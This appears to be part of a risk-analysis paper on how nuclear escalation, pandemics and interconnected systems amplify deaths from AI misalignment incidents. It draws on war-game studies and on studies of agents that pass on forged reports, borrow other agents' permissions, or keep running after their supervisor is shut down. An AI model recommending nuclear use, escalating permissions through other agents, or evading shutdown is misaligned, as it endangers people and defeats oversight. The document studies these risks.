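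In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

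All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the player intended. An equally small error would have been much less serious earlier in the crisis, when the players were still moving troops.

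GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, the result suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another.

The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models also received profiles of their leaders, one of whom was prone to dramatic gestures and had a high tolerance for risk. A model that escalates under those conditions may be playing well, so the games are poor evidence of misalignment.

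Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked eight models single questions about 151 crises and policy decisions. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Repeated decisions explain part of the gap between the two studies. If both players in a 16-turn game used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of their decisions, the highest rate Jensen's team found for any model, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. Payne found it in 95% of games, about twice as many, so differences in model versions and game design must also contribute to the gap.

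The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and the study includes no human answers for comparison.

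Neither study estimates the probability of a launch. For bad advice to cause one, a crisis has to occur, a government has to consult the model, the model has to recommend nuclear use, the leader has to agree and the military has to carry out the order. The experiments measure only the third step, in invented situations with no one to challenge the advice. If a model recommends nuclear use in 2% of crises and leaders follow such advice once in a thousand times, the chance per crisis is 1 in 50,000. If they follow it one time in ten, the chance is 1 in 500. Simulations without human leaders can't show which figure is closer.

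### How many people would die

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. A single modern weapon used against troops in a remote area might kill far fewer, while an attack on several large cities would almost certainly kill more than a million. The value of *s* therefore depends mainly on the targets and on whether the fighting stops after the first explosion.

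In larger wars, most of the possible deaths are from hunger. Burning cities produce soot, and if enough of it rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled this in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (Nature Food, 2022).

| War | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
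| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, and people would probably find ways to save some of those lives.

The larger dispute is about how much smoke would rise high enough to affect the climate. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the war would have little effect on the climate. Robock and two colleagues replied that the simulated site resembled a suburb, with too little to burn, and that a dense city could produce a firestorm that lifts the smoke much higher. Nobody can settle this by experiment,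 and the answer may differ from city to city.

The dispute over soot hardly affects whether a war would kill a million people, because the explosions alone would kill more than that. But it makes a very large difference to expected deaths. In the smallest war in the table, the toll is 27 million if the soot washes out and up to 282 million if it doesn't. The dispute also matters for extinction risk, since RAND expected survivors even from a war that used every warhead.

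### Ranges for *q* and *s*

| Input | Basis | Range to try |
|---|---|---|
| *q* with nine armed states | None; invented | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase in *q* with twelve | Invented count of dangerous rivalries | 1.4 to 3.1 times |
| *s*, for a million deaths | Judgement about targets and escalation | 0.1 to 0.9 |

As before, there is one incident a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the AI directly causes more than a million deaths. At the top of the ranges for *q* and *s*, the nuclear route adds 9 in 100,000 to that chance, for a total of 10 in 100,000. Three more nuclear states then raise the total to between about 14 and 29 in 100,000, an amplification of 1.4 to 2.9. At the bottom of those ranges, even the larger increase in *q* raises the total by only 2%.

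Governments could narrow the range for *q* by running exercises. They could give trained officers and advisers AI summaries that contain deliberate errors, vary the time available, and count how often someone catches an error before the deadline. The results would probably be secret, but even if governments published only a comparison between eight-minute and twenty-minute deadlines, analysts would learn more about *q* from it than from another war game between two language models.

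## Estimating the effect of interconnected systems

A pathogen or a nuclear war adds a new way for a misalignment incident to kill people, while connections between systems mostly extend harm the incident was already causing. For example, when an AI agent disables one hospital's computers, the number of deaths depends on whether the outage spreads to other hospitals and whether those hospitals can take the first hospital's patients.

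Three kinds of connection matter here:

- Services may need one another. Power stations rely on communication networks for control, and those networks rely on the power stations for electricity.
- Many organisations may use the same supplier or the same foundation model, even if they have no dealings with one another.
- AI agents may exchange messages or act on one another's output, as when one agent drafts an order and another pays for it.

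A failure spreads from one service or agent to the next. A faulty supplier can also stop all its users at once, and cutting the links between those users would not help.

### How far a failure spreads

Suppose that each failed system causes *R* others to fail, on average. One initial failure then causes *R* more, those cause *R*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

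This is a branching process, and the arithmetic is the same as in the disease example, where 100 cases led to a total of 500 when each case infected an average of 0.8 others. The table assumes that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, and that there are always more systems left to fail.

| *R* | Expected failures | Chance of at least 100 | Chance of at least 1,000 |
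|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 60 billion | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 60 |

The median cascade has only two failures whether *R* is 0.9 or 0.99, so someone who watched a few ordinary cascades could not tell which value *R* had.

As *R* approaches 1, the chance of more than *n* failures approaches 0.8/√*n*. This is a Pareto tail with an exponent (α) of 0.5, which is much heavier than the baseline tail, whose exponent is 1. When *R* is below 1, the heavier tail ends at around 2/(1 − *R*)² failures, which is 200 for an *R* of 0.9 and 20,000 for an *R* of 0.99. If every failed system kills ten people and *R* is 0.99, 7% of incidents kill at least a thousand people, compared with 1% in the baseline. But only about 1 in 770,000 incidents kills at least a million, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the baseline. Lowering α to 0.5 without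 including the cutoff would put the chance of at least a million deaths at 1 in 316.

If *R* is above 1, some cascades stop only when they run out of systems. At an *R* of 1.1, about 18% of initial failures lead to such a cascade. A small design change can raise *R* above 1. If each agent sends its output to three others, and each recipient has a 30% chance of acting on an error and passing it on, *R* is 0.9. With four recipients instead of three, *R* is 1.2, even though each agent is as reliable as before.

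### Services that need one another

A branching process describes infrastructure only roughly, because a power station can often keep running after several of its neighbours fail. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani et al., 2009) models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. A station or computer also stops working if it loses contact with the main part of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers stop, which cuts off other computers and stops the stations paired with them. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until no more stations or computers fail.

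In a mathematical model of random networks whose members have four links on average, a single network keeps a large working part until 75% of its members have failed at random, but two networks that depend on each other collapse after about 39% have failed. Just before that point, about 31% of each network still works, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves almost nothing. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, notes that isolated networks decline continuously rather than collapsing suddenly like this. Operators of coupled networks might therefore have little warning before a collapse.

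Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a single network with a few very well-connected hubs survives random failures better than one with evenly spread links, but that a coupled pair of such networks is more fragile than a pair with evenly spread links. This is because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected member of the other.

These percentages are not forecasts for real power grids. In the model, every station fails as soon as its computer does, whereas a hospital with a generator can lose the grid for days and keep treating patients. AI could also add dependencies that planners have not mapped. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of an AI system that controls the water supply for cooling the data centres AI runs on. They expect AI in closed settings to pose less severe risks.

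But closing a system off also prevents other systems from helping it. Suppose a region loses 50 megawatts of electricity, and each of ten neighbouring regions can supply up to 10 extra megawatts before its generators shut down to prevent damage. If the regions share a grid, each neighbour supplies 5 megawatts and nobody loses power. If the loss is 200 megawatts, each neighbour has to supply 20, all ten shut down, and eleven regions go dark. Without the shared grid, one region would go dark in either case.

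Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found a similar pattern in a 2015 model of banks, in which dense links absorb small losses but spread large ones. Because small outages are much more common than large ones, an analyst who estimated *R* from ordinary outages could wrongly conclude that links also protect people in the worst incidents.

### One hundred users of one supplier

If a hundred hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious computer failure in a given year, the expected number of failures is one a year, whether the hospitals fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, ten or more fail in the same year only about once in 13 million years. If they all depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing each year, all 100 fail together in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other years.

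A shared supplier can raise the expected number of deaths even if the expected number of hospital failures stays the same, because ambulances can go to another hospital when only one fails. Suppose that each hospital failure kills two people if the other hospitals are working and twenty if none are. Independent failures then kill about 2 people a year, while the shared supplier causes 0.01 × 100 × 20 = 20 deaths a year, an amplification of 10.

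A large supplier may be more reliable than a hundred small computer departments. If its chance of failing were 0.1% instead of 1%, expected deaths would fall back to 2 a year. In this example, the supplier has to be ten times as reliable to match the expected deaths under the small departments, and a single failure would still kill 2,000 people.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The outage did not involve misaligned AI, but it is a well-documented failure of a shared supplier. An analyst who only counted connected devices would have greatly underestimated the danger. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, and attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's many customers that run critical services.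 According to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest American companies by revenue, including all the airlines among them.

The $5.4 billion estimate comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from a firm that sells insurance against such outages. It covers only direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Average losses per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Health care lost the most in total, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, but the estimate does not show whether any patients died.

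Although millions of devices failed, *R* between them was close to zero, because each one received the bad update directly from CrowdStrike. The best safeguard against such failures is to release updates gradually. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the devices first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. Connections also helped with the repair, since Microsoft worked with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses to find the quickest fixes.

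### Whether different AI models fail together

Hospitals could buy AI systems from several companies to avoid depending on one. That protects them only if the systems fail at different times.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

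They also simulated how this affects people who need only one favourable decision. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the employers' choices were independent.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't prevent errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

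An experiment with AI agents found an even closer link between failures. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link, but they detected no further difference when that model also came from a different company. Kim and colleagues, who studied a much larger set of models, did find that the company mattered.

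Suppose a hospital has two AI systems, one backing up the other, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. With the 90% overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both are down 0.95% of the time, so the second system is almost useless as a backup. They measured the overlap for only one fairly small model, and it may be quite different for others.

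The overlap can also be misleading when two systems fail at different rates. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 2%, the overlap can't exceed 50%, even if the more reliable system never fails alone. Analysts should instead record how often both fail at once.

Adding more models has a limit too. If *N* models make errors with variance σ², and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

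σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

As *N* grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for seven models that traded a simulated asset, using the part of each trade that did not respond to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. Averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model, which is roughly the reduction that two independent models would give. More capable models were more alike. Seven models are a small sample, but Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in three larger datasets or tasks.

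Ross and colleagues then showed that similar behaviour among AI traders can make a market more or less accurate. When the traders had accurate information, markets with more of them followed the asset's true value more closely, because they all corrected the same errors. When they all read the same false commentary, the market's error was five to seven times that of a market with no AI traders. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, has warned that common models and data could make institutions act alike.

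Most of these studies measure mistakes, and misaligned aims might not follow the same pattern. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that a model which misbehaves in one setting, for example by writing insecure code, tends to misbehave in unrelated ones. If so, one defect in a widely used model could cause several kinds of harm in different industries.

### Agents that act on one another's output

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect networks to become larger, faster and denser as AI agents replace people in them. To illustrate one danger, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions about an article correctly from its text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. Each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining facts on average, which a check of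 any single rewrite could easily miss. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the exact rate matters less than the finding that small errors compound.

How readily an error spreads depends on the kind of link between agents. In an experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), agents accepted a forged report in 85% of trials when it arrived as the result of work they had delegated, but in 46% when the same text came as a message from an equal. If every agent that accepted such a report passed it on to two others, *R* would be 1.7 for delegated work and 0.92 for messages. The estimate for messages comes from only 39 trials, and its margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 1.2, so the experiment can't show whether a cascade of messages would die out.

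The same study traced the problem to weak agents rather than delegation itself. A strong model made more errors when a weaker model read documents for it, but not when an equally strong model did. Replacing the weakest agent may therefore help more than removing links between agents.

Permissions can spread along with errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks permission to do something can ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. It also warns that when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the agents working for it may keep running. In that case, stopping the system that failed first would not end the incident.

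Agents can also mislead one another without exchanging messages. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 168,480 agents recommend songs from their titles and lyrics. Some could see how many recommendations each song already had. When the list put the most popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did. This held for all 13 models.

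In an older experiment with people, early favourites also gained an advantage, but in 15 of 16 groups later choices moved back towards what people liked independently. The AI groups did not consistently move back in this way. The comparison is rough because the people heard the songs, while the agents only read the lyrics.

More capable models were less swayed by popularity, but Ross and Kim found that more capable models also make more similar errors. Better models might therefore lower *R* between agents while making it more likely that all the agents fail at once. If so, safeguards that only check messages between agents will become less useful as models improve.

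*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rare deviation by one agent can endanger a whole system if it spreads faster than other agents correct it. The paper was a response to reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated with one another. Almost all the evidence comes from experiments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

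### Which effect dominates

A new link does more good than harm if it speeds up repair by a larger factor than it speeds up the spread of failures. Suppose a failed system disables others at a rate of 0.4 a day and takes one day to repair, so that *R* is 0.4 and the expected cascade is 1.7 failures. If a new data link raises the rate of spread to 0.6 a day and repairs still take a day, the expected cascade grows to 2.5 failures. If the link also lets engineers finish repairs in half a day, *R* falls to 0.3 and the expected cascade shrinks to 1.4 failures. An analyst therefore has to measure both rates, with and without the link, for large failures as well as small ones.

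Past incidents give only an imprecise estimate of *R*. Suppose that 20 AI incidents, each starting with one failed system, led to 100 failures in all. If failed systems caused the other 80 failures, then *R*, the average number of further failures each one causes, is about 0.8. The 95% range is roughly 0.62 to 0.975, which implies an expected cascade of 3 to 40 failures. But if 50 of those 80 systems failed because they shared a supplier, *R* is only 0.3, so the analyst needs to know the cause of each failure as well as the number of failures.

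Researchers can deliberately introduce errors into systems of AI agents and record which agents act on them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) combines tests of individual agents to predict which arrangements spread errors most, but ranking arrangements does not give a value for *R*. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses records of agents' work to estimate separately how correct and incorrect agents affect the next one. Separate estimates are useful because an agent can stop an error as well as pass it on.

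Two routes then enter the calculation. A share *f* of incidents disables something that other systems need and starts a cascade, and a share *g* disables a supplier with *K* users. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of failed systems and α is 1, the amplification of the rate of million-death incidents is about

1 + *fR*/(1 − *R*) + *g*(*K* − 1)

| Input | Basis | Range to try |
|---|---|---|
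| *f*, incidents that start a cascade | None; invented | 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 |
| *R* | None for AI incidents; invented | 0.3 to 0.95 |
| *g*, incidents that disable a shared supplier | None; invented | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| *K*, users of that supplier | Countable in principle | 100 to 1,000 |

The amplification is about 1.005 at the bottom of these ranges and 11.5 at the top. It could exceed 11.5 if hospitals that fail together have nowhere to send their patients. The upper figure depends mostly on *R*. Lowering *R* from 0.95 to 0.8, with everything else at the top of its range, reduces the amplification to 4.

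## Combining the effects without double counting

With inputs at the top of their ranges, wider access to pathogens multiplies the frequency of million-death incidents by 3.4, three more nuclear-armed states multiply it by 2.9, and connections between systems multiply it by 11.5. Multiplying these ratios gives a combined amplification of 113, and adding up the increases gives about 16. Both results are far too high because each ratio has a different baseline.

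The combined effect is better calculated from the underlying rates than from the ratios. Per 100,000 incidents, disasters from direct harm rise from 1 to 11.5, biological disasters from 1.6 to 7.9, and nuclear disasters from 9 to 28. The total rises from 11.6 to about 47, which is only about fourfold, because the factor of 11.5 applies only to direct harm, which causes less than a tenth of the disasters at the start. This calculation assumes that connections between systems don't change the biological and nuclear routes. If they do, the total depends on how the risks interact.

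### Sums, products and overlaps

Suppose a shared supplier doubles the number of hospitals an outage reaches, and a shortage of ambulances triples the deaths at each one. Together they multiply deaths by six. Adding the two increases, 100% and 200%, would give a factor of only four. But the factor of six is right only if the multipliers measure separate effects. If both partly measure how long patients wait for treatment, the combined effect could be closer to three.

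When separate routes can lead to the same disaster, adding their chances overstates the total risk. If two independent routes have chances of 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The sum is 0.5 because it double-counts the 6% of cases in which both occur. For rare disasters this correction is negligible, since independent routes with chances of 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000 coincide in one of every five billion incidents.

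Wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently causes a larger proportional error when failures are rarer. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if they are independent, and up to 10% if a common cause disables both. If each fails one time in a thousand, the chance that both fail ranges from one in a million to one in a thousand. An analyst with little time should therefore check whether the safeguards are independent before checking whether the routes are.

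Expected deaths are simpler to combine. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that expected losses add up whether or not the losses are independent, provided that they use the same unit and cover the same period, and that no loss is counted twice. If the routes with chances of 0.2 and 0.3 would each kill a different million people, the expected toll is 500,000 however often the two disasters coincide. But the chance of at least one disaster ranges from 0.3, if the less likely one occurs only alongside the other, to 0.5, if they never occur together. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn that the probability of a catastrophe is not interchangeable with expected loss.

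To add the losses from several risks, the analyst has to estimate each loss in the world where the risks interact. If a computer outage slows the response to an epidemic, a study of epidemics in normal times will underestimate the epidemic's deaths, and adding the deaths from the outage itself won't correct the error.

### Common causes

Progress in AI can raise several risks at once, because the improvements that lead companies to deploy more agents may also make models better at biology. Competition can shorten safety testing and push hospitals towards the same cheap supplier. War can also shorten testing while putting nuclear forces on alert.

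If the number of incidents a year, λ, and the average deaths per incident, *m*, both vary from year to year, expected yearly deaths are

E[λ*m*] = E[λ] × E[*m*] + Cov(λ, *m*)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when years with more incidents also tend to have deadlier ones. Suppose that nine years in ten have one incident that kills 100 people, and the tenth has five incidents that kill 1,000 each. Averaged over the years, there are 1.4 incidents a year and 190 deaths per incident, and the product is 266 deaths a year. The true average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 590 deaths a year. The covariance is the difference of 324, more than half of the total.

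It also changes the amplification. If nuclear alerts are the only reason that incidents in a crisis are deadlier, the comparison world has the same incidents, but each kills 100 people, for a total of 140 deaths a year. The amplification is then 590/140, or 4.2. Using the average *m* would give 1.9.

A common cause can also raise one risk and lower another. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the dangers of several political responses to advanced AI:

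| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low |
| American national project | High | Low | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid |
| States threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Mid | Low | High |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for the halt. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to treat competition as a single variable that raises every risk. Rivalry between companies spreads dangerous capabilities, while a government racing its rivals may guard them closely. Threats of sabotage could slow AI development and make war more likely, which would give λ and the nuclear route a negative covariance.

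### Routes that block or prepare for one another

Some disasters, such as human extinction, prevent others from happening later. An extinction hazard with a constant rate of 1% a year has a 39% chance of occurring within fifty years if it is the only one. Two such hazards, if independent, have a 63% chance between them, and each accounts for 32%, because in some histories the other strikes first. Removing either hazard would lower the total by only 24 percentage points, because the other would still have a 39% chance of occurring. The correct figure for the same hazard is therefore 39%, 32% or 24%, depending on whether it measures the hazard's risk alone, its contribution to the combined risk, or the reduction from removing it.

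Pre-emption also makes amplification look smaller over long periods. Adding the second hazard doubles the yearly rate but multiplies the chance over fifty years by only 1.6. Comparing yearly rates avoids this problem. Pre-emption is rarely an issue for disasters that kill a million people, since the world can suffer several of them.

The 63% figure assumes independence. In *On competing risk and degradation processes*, Singpurwalla (2006) imagines an item that fails when its accumulated hazard exceeds an unknown limit. If the item has separate, independent limits for two dangers, their hazards add, and the chance of failure in this example is 63%. If it has a single limit and fails when either hazard alone exceeds it, only the larger hazard matters, and the chance is 39%.

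Singpurwalla presents these two cases as general limits, but they hold only if strength against one danger tends to come with strength against the other. Another formula in his paper covers the opposite case and gives a figure as high as 71%. A health service run from a single centre might be an example, responding well to epidemics but poorly to computer failures.

The order of events can matter too. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (Webster, 2018) gives the example of a wildfire that makes a later mudslide much more likely. Likewise, a computer outage can slow the response to an epidemic that follows it but not to one that is already over. Three events can occur in six orders, and five events in 120 orders, each with its own probability. Webster notes that if one order is much more likely than the rest, an analyst needs to calculate only that one.

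He also considers routes that exclude each other from the start, as they do for a misaligned agent that gets only one attempt.

A route that requires several failures can become more dangerous over time even if the risk of each failure is constant. Suppose two safeguards each have a 1% yearly chance of failing and nobody repairs them. The chance that both have failed is about 0.01% after one year and 0.9% after ten, roughly ninety times higher. Using a single constant rate for the whole route would miss this increase. Regular repairs would prevent most of it.

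### A worked example

This example uses invented inputs and assumes one misalignment incident a year and a threshold of a million deaths. Connections between systems double the chance of reaching that threshold by the direct route, because outages reach more hospitals. They raise the chance by half for the biological route, because outages delay the response to an epidemic, and by half for the nuclear route, because emergency services depend on the same networks.

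| Route | Disasters per 100,000 years, without connections | With connections |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 2 |
| Biological | 2 | 3 |
| Nuclear | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4 | 6.5 |

The full rate is 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one chance in 300 over fifty years. The direct route alone gives 10⁻⁵ a year, so the amplification factor is 6.5.

An analyst who studied each auxiliary risk separately would find that biology adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the direct route's 10⁻⁵, while nuclear weapons and connections add 10⁻⁵ each. These sum to 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the true total is 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ because the risks interact. Connections add another 10⁻⁵ through their effect on biological disasters and 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ through their effect on nuclear ones. Multiplying the separate amplifications of 3, 2 and 2 would give 12, nearly twice the true amplification of 6.5.

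The interaction also makes it hard to say how much each risk contributes. The next table uses the same unit, disasters per 100,000 years.

| Auxiliary risk | Increase if it is added alone | Decrease if it is removed from the full world | Average over all orders of adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Nuclear | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Connections | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

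The auxiliary risks together add 5.5 disasters. The decreases from removing each risk separately add up to 7, because removing either of two interacting risks removes their whole interaction, which is then counted twice. The decrease is the right figure for a government that can reduce only one risk, as long as it isn't added to the decreases for the others. The averages, which economists call Shapley values, add up to 5.5. They divide the total among the risks, but no policy would reduce disasters by those amounts.

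A common cause that made incidents both more frequent and more dangerous would raise the total again. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis with three incidents, while other years average about 0.8, so that the overall average is still one a year. Suppose also that an incident during a crisis is ten times as likely to lead to a nuclear disaster, but the average of that chance over all years is still 1.5 in 100,000. The nuclear route then contributes 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year instead of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the total is 7.9 × 10⁻⁵. Because both averages are unchanged, the increase comes entirely from the covariance between the number of incidents and the chance that each leads to a nuclear disaster.

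### How published estimates can count an event twice

In the worked example, every disaster belongs to one route, but published estimates seldom divide disasters the same way. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an essay contest, assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability at most kinds of work, by 2070. On that assumption, it estimates a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control over AI and a 6.0% chance from other AI-related routes, such as pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes more likely, for a total of 11.7%.

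These two figures can be added because each catastrophe is counted in only one category. If misaligned AI corrupts public information and this leads to a full-scale nuclear war, the war counts as loss of control. An analyst who took 5.7% as the risk from misaligned AI alone, then added a nuclear route, would count that war twice. If a fifth of the 5.7% came through nuclear war, the correct baseline would be about 4.6%, but the estimate doesn't include that breakdown. The 6.0% can't be used as the amplification either, because those catastrophes don't require AI to escape control.

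The estimate is also rough in ways that affect both categories. It multiplies two public forecasts, a 38% chance that the world's population falls by a tenth within five years and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe is due to AI. It then divides the result, 17%, by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe. That division assumes that every AI catastrophe happens in a world with AGI by 2070, although the forecasts run to 2100 and could include failures of weaker systems. The paper uses single numbers throughout and concedes that a proper treatment of uncertainty might change its conclusion.

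### Three kinds of model

Analysts can organise calculations like these in several ways.

| Model | What it represents | What it needs | What an analyst can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that produce one disaster | A chance for each failure | Common causes, order and timing |
| Bayesian network | How some events change the chance of others | A chance for every combination of causes | Loops, in which an effect worsens its own cause |
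| Simulation with feedback | Change over time, including loops | An equation and a rate for every link | How much of the result comes from invented equations |

An analyst builds a fault tree by starting with the disaster and working backwards through its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with an "or" if any one of them is enough, and with an "and" if all of them must happen. For the two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the usual calculation assumes independence and gives a 1% chance that both fail. The tree includes a common cause only if the analyst thinks of it and adds it as a separate failure.

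A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause of failure directly. Suppose that a crisis is under way 10% of the time, and that each of two safeguards fails 50% of the time during a crisis and 5.6% of the time otherwise. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but both fail together 2.8% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. In the same network, learning that one safeguard has failed raises the chance of a crisis from 10% to 50% and the chance that the other has failed from 10% to 28%. Bayesian networks can need many inputs, however. An event with five possible causes requires 32 probabilities, most of which nobody has measured.

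Ordinary Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one such loop, in which a communications failure hinders repairs and therefore lasts longer. If the repairs would take 10 days with working communications, and every day of the failure adds *g* days to them, the failure lasts 10/(1 − *g*) days. That is 20 days if *g* is 0.5, 50 if it is 0.8 and 100 if it is 0.9. Once *g* reaches 1, the repairs never finish. A simulation can follow such a loop through several services at once, but its result may depend almost entirely on a guessed number like *g*. Sienicki and Sienicki note that feedback can also help, because a good response can reduce a disruption at each step.

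The worked example needs only a fault tree with a second set of rates for the connected world. The crisis years need a small network. A simulation is worthwhile when a feedback loop could plausibly dominate the result and someone has measured how fast repairs happen.

### Polycrisis

Some accounts of AI catastrophe depend mainly on how different harms interact. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues only that three claims are plausible enough to deserve attention: AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment; together these harms will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects; and the result could be an existential catastrophe.

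His main mechanism is that society loses its ability to respond. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments, and repeated emergencies can exhaust them. Rich people who are insulated from the damage may see little reason to act, and disinformation can keep people from agreeing on what is wrong. Each of these would make every other harm harder to contain.

Emergencies that happen at the same time can easily do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose a government can manage two emergencies at a time, and an emergency kills 1,000 people if the government manages it and 10,000 if it does not. Three emergencies in different years kill 3,000 people, while three at once kill 12,000.

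But the three emergencies have to coincide. If they are independent and each is under way 10% of the time, all three overlap only 0.1% of the time, so Ord's objection to double catastrophes applies. If each is under way 90% of the time, all three overlap 73% of the time. Bales's case is therefore stronger for lasting conditions such as inequality and distrust than for sudden shocks such as cyberattacks.

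Bales cites Covid as evidence that crises can exhaust a country, because at its peaks British health services had little spare capacity. That supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't show that harms from AI would be large enough to trigger it. He deliberately sets aside effects that might reduce harm, such as AI making governments more capable or an early accident leading to regulation that prevents later ones. His paper therefore can't show whether the interactions would do more harm than good overall. Researchers could test part of the mechanism by comparing deaths per hospital computer failure during epidemic peaks with the rate at other times.

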